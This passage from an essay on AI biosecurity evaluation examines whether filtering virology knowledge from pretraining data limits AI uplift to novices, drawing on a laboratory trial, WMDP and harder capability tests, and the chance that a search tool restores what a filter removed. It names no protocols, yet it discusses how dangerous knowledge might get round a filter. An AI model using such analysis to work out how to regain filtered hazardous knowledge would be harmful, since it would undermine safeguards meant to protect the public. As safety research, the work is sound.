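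The advantage was far smaller when people had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to learn five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Everyone had the internet, and 77 people could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use.

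The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

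So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by a quarter to AI more than doubling it. Both the estimate and the finding that a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked suggest a modest benefit.

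Several things could explain the gap between the two studies. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Users with more skill or better models might have got more help.

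### What the laboratory trial implies for filtering

Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and nobody in the trial used a filtered model. The result bears on filtering only indirectly, by estimating how much help a filter could take away. The interval includes both almost no increase in a novice's chance of success and more than a doubling of it, so a filter might have little to prevent or could matter a good deal. The trial is therefore neither a case against filtering nor evidence that it would work.

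A filter would also remove only part of the help. The AI group's largest gain was in growing cells, which is routine in laboratories that have nothing to do with weapons, and most developers would want a model to keep that knowledge. O'Brien's keyword list may have removed some of it anyway. The printed sample includes T4 DNA ligase and Taq DNA polymerase, two standard laboratory enzymes, and Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium, a liquid used to grow cells. The strong filter would discard any document that mentioned two of these. The filtered models may therefore give worse practical laboratory advice, which WMDP doesn't measure, and this would hinder both would-be attackers and students.

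A direct test would give one group of novices a filtered model and another group its unfiltered baseline. If it used the same main measure, it would need about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. That assumes 6.6% of the filtered group would complete the core sequence and the baseline would make success 1.32 times as likely, which is the pooled analysis's estimate of AI's effect on that sequence. About 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in growing cells. Counting the steps each person reached would probably be more practical than counting finished viruses.

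### Models too weak for harder tests

O'Brien's models would be of little use in such a trial. They have no chat training, and by the formula used earlier, even the unfiltered baseline could answer only about a quarter of the shortcut-free multiple-choice questions without guessing. The experiment shows that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, but this model couldn't have helped an attacker much even without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP tests factual knowledge, and that dangerous ability may also depend on interpreting images and using software tools.

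Several leading models now score around 80% or higher on WMDP biology, which leaves little room to tell them apart. A score that high also doesn't show whether a model can do anything harder than recall facts.

The tests that might replace WMDP are harder partly because of how researchers score them. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and a related Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, each question has several statements, typically between four and ten, and any number of them may be true. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones:

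accuracy = questions with exactly the right set selected ÷ all questions

With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so a blind guess is right about 7% of the time. With ten there are 1,023, so a blind guess is almost never right. This largely removes the 25% guessing floor that makes small differences on WMDP hard to interpret.

The scoring also exaggerates differences in knowledge. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets 0.9⁵, or 59%, of five-statement questions right. At 80% per statement it gets 33%, and at 60% only 8%. A moderate loss of knowledge from filtering could therefore look like a severe one. Because a weak model scores near zero with or without filtering, an experiment with models like O'Brien's would probably show no effect on these tests.

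Current open-weight models match or outperform human experts on some of these tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives scores for 13 open models on the 200 text-only questions of the molecular biology test. The scores range from 43.2% to 59.3%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 48.5%. The median for expert biologists, who answered questions matched to their expertise, is below 33%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of the Virology Capabilities Test found that the best model they tried outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that even a model built for programming roughly matched the human experts on the virology and pathogen tests.

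Beam gives a rough idea of what a filtering experiment at this level would cost. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a hundred times the compute for one of O'Brien's models, and the experiment would need at least two such runs. Reflection filtered Beam's pretraining data for safety, but it describes removing sexual content and personal information, and leaves filters for other specific harms for later.

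The little evidence from a more capable model is discouraging. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. They suggest that success may depend on details of the filter that developers often don't disclose. They call for more research on how realistic changes to training data affect frontier models.

Better exams wouldn't establish practical ability either. Reflection warns that a score on the molecular biology test doesn't show whether a model can complete laboratory work or improve a user's performance. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, but those models gave novices at most modest help.

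### Looking up what the filter removed

WMDP measures the knowledge stored in a model's weights, but many deployed models can also search the web. Most of the text a filter removes came from web pages or published papers, so a search tool can often find it. O'Brien's filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues respond that when a search would find the hazardous information, the model probably adds little, because the person could have searched without it. If they are right, tests should still mainly measure what the model remembers. Zhang's results make this doubtful. Novices without AI could search the web for as long as the task allowed, yet they answered only 5.1% of the virology questions correctly, against 27.7% for those with AI. The models therefore added something to web search. They may have supplied remembered knowledge,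 which a filter can remove, or skill at finding and interpreting sources, which a filter is meant to leave intact.

Another task in the same study offers some evidence for the second explanation. In a long virology design problem, everyone received the published paper it was based on, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already contained the information the models would otherwise have helped people find. If so, a filtered model with a search tool might still provide much of that help. But this evidence is weak, because the participants' instructions accidentally omitted a required section and some of the models refused to answer.

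A filtered model could also turn out to be bad at searching. Someone who has never read any virology may not know which terms to look for, or which of two conflicting papers to believe, and the same could be true of a model. O'Brien's open-book test avoided this difficulty by supplying the right abstract. A better test would ask a filtered model and its baseline the same questions twice, once from memory and once with a search tool, and compare the gaps:

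share of the effect that remains = gap with search ÷ gap without search

If the baseline outscored the filtered model by 35 points from memory and by 7 points with search, only a fifth of the filter's effect would remain in ordinary use. This experiment also needs models that can use a search tool well.

### The case for proxy tests

Researchers can't publish a more realistic exam without helping attackers, so any public experiment that others can check has to use a stand-in. Even with a stand-in, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, as a precaution.

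Experiments that use a harmless subject as a stand-in for a dangerous one can still show cause and effect. Comparing matched models can show that removing text on a specialised subject makes a model worse at that subject. Pretraining works the same way on harmless and dangerous virology, so a method that keeps the harmless kind out of a model has a fair chance of keeping out the dangerous kind, provided the filter can recognise it.

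That argument supports the method more than any particular filter, and it doesn't justify treating the size of an effect as a measure of safety. Halving a WMDP score doesn't halve the danger. Losing a few facts could be enough to stop a project that depends on many of them and has no source but the model. But losing half the facts might make no difference if the missing ones are easy to find elsewhere.

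Governments and AI companies could check whether WMDP scores reflect danger by giving the baseline and several filtered models a secret exam on truly dangerous knowledge and publishing only the scores. If the filters that lowered WMDP scores most also lowered the secret exam scores most, outsiders would have a reason to trust WMDP as a guide to choosing a filter.
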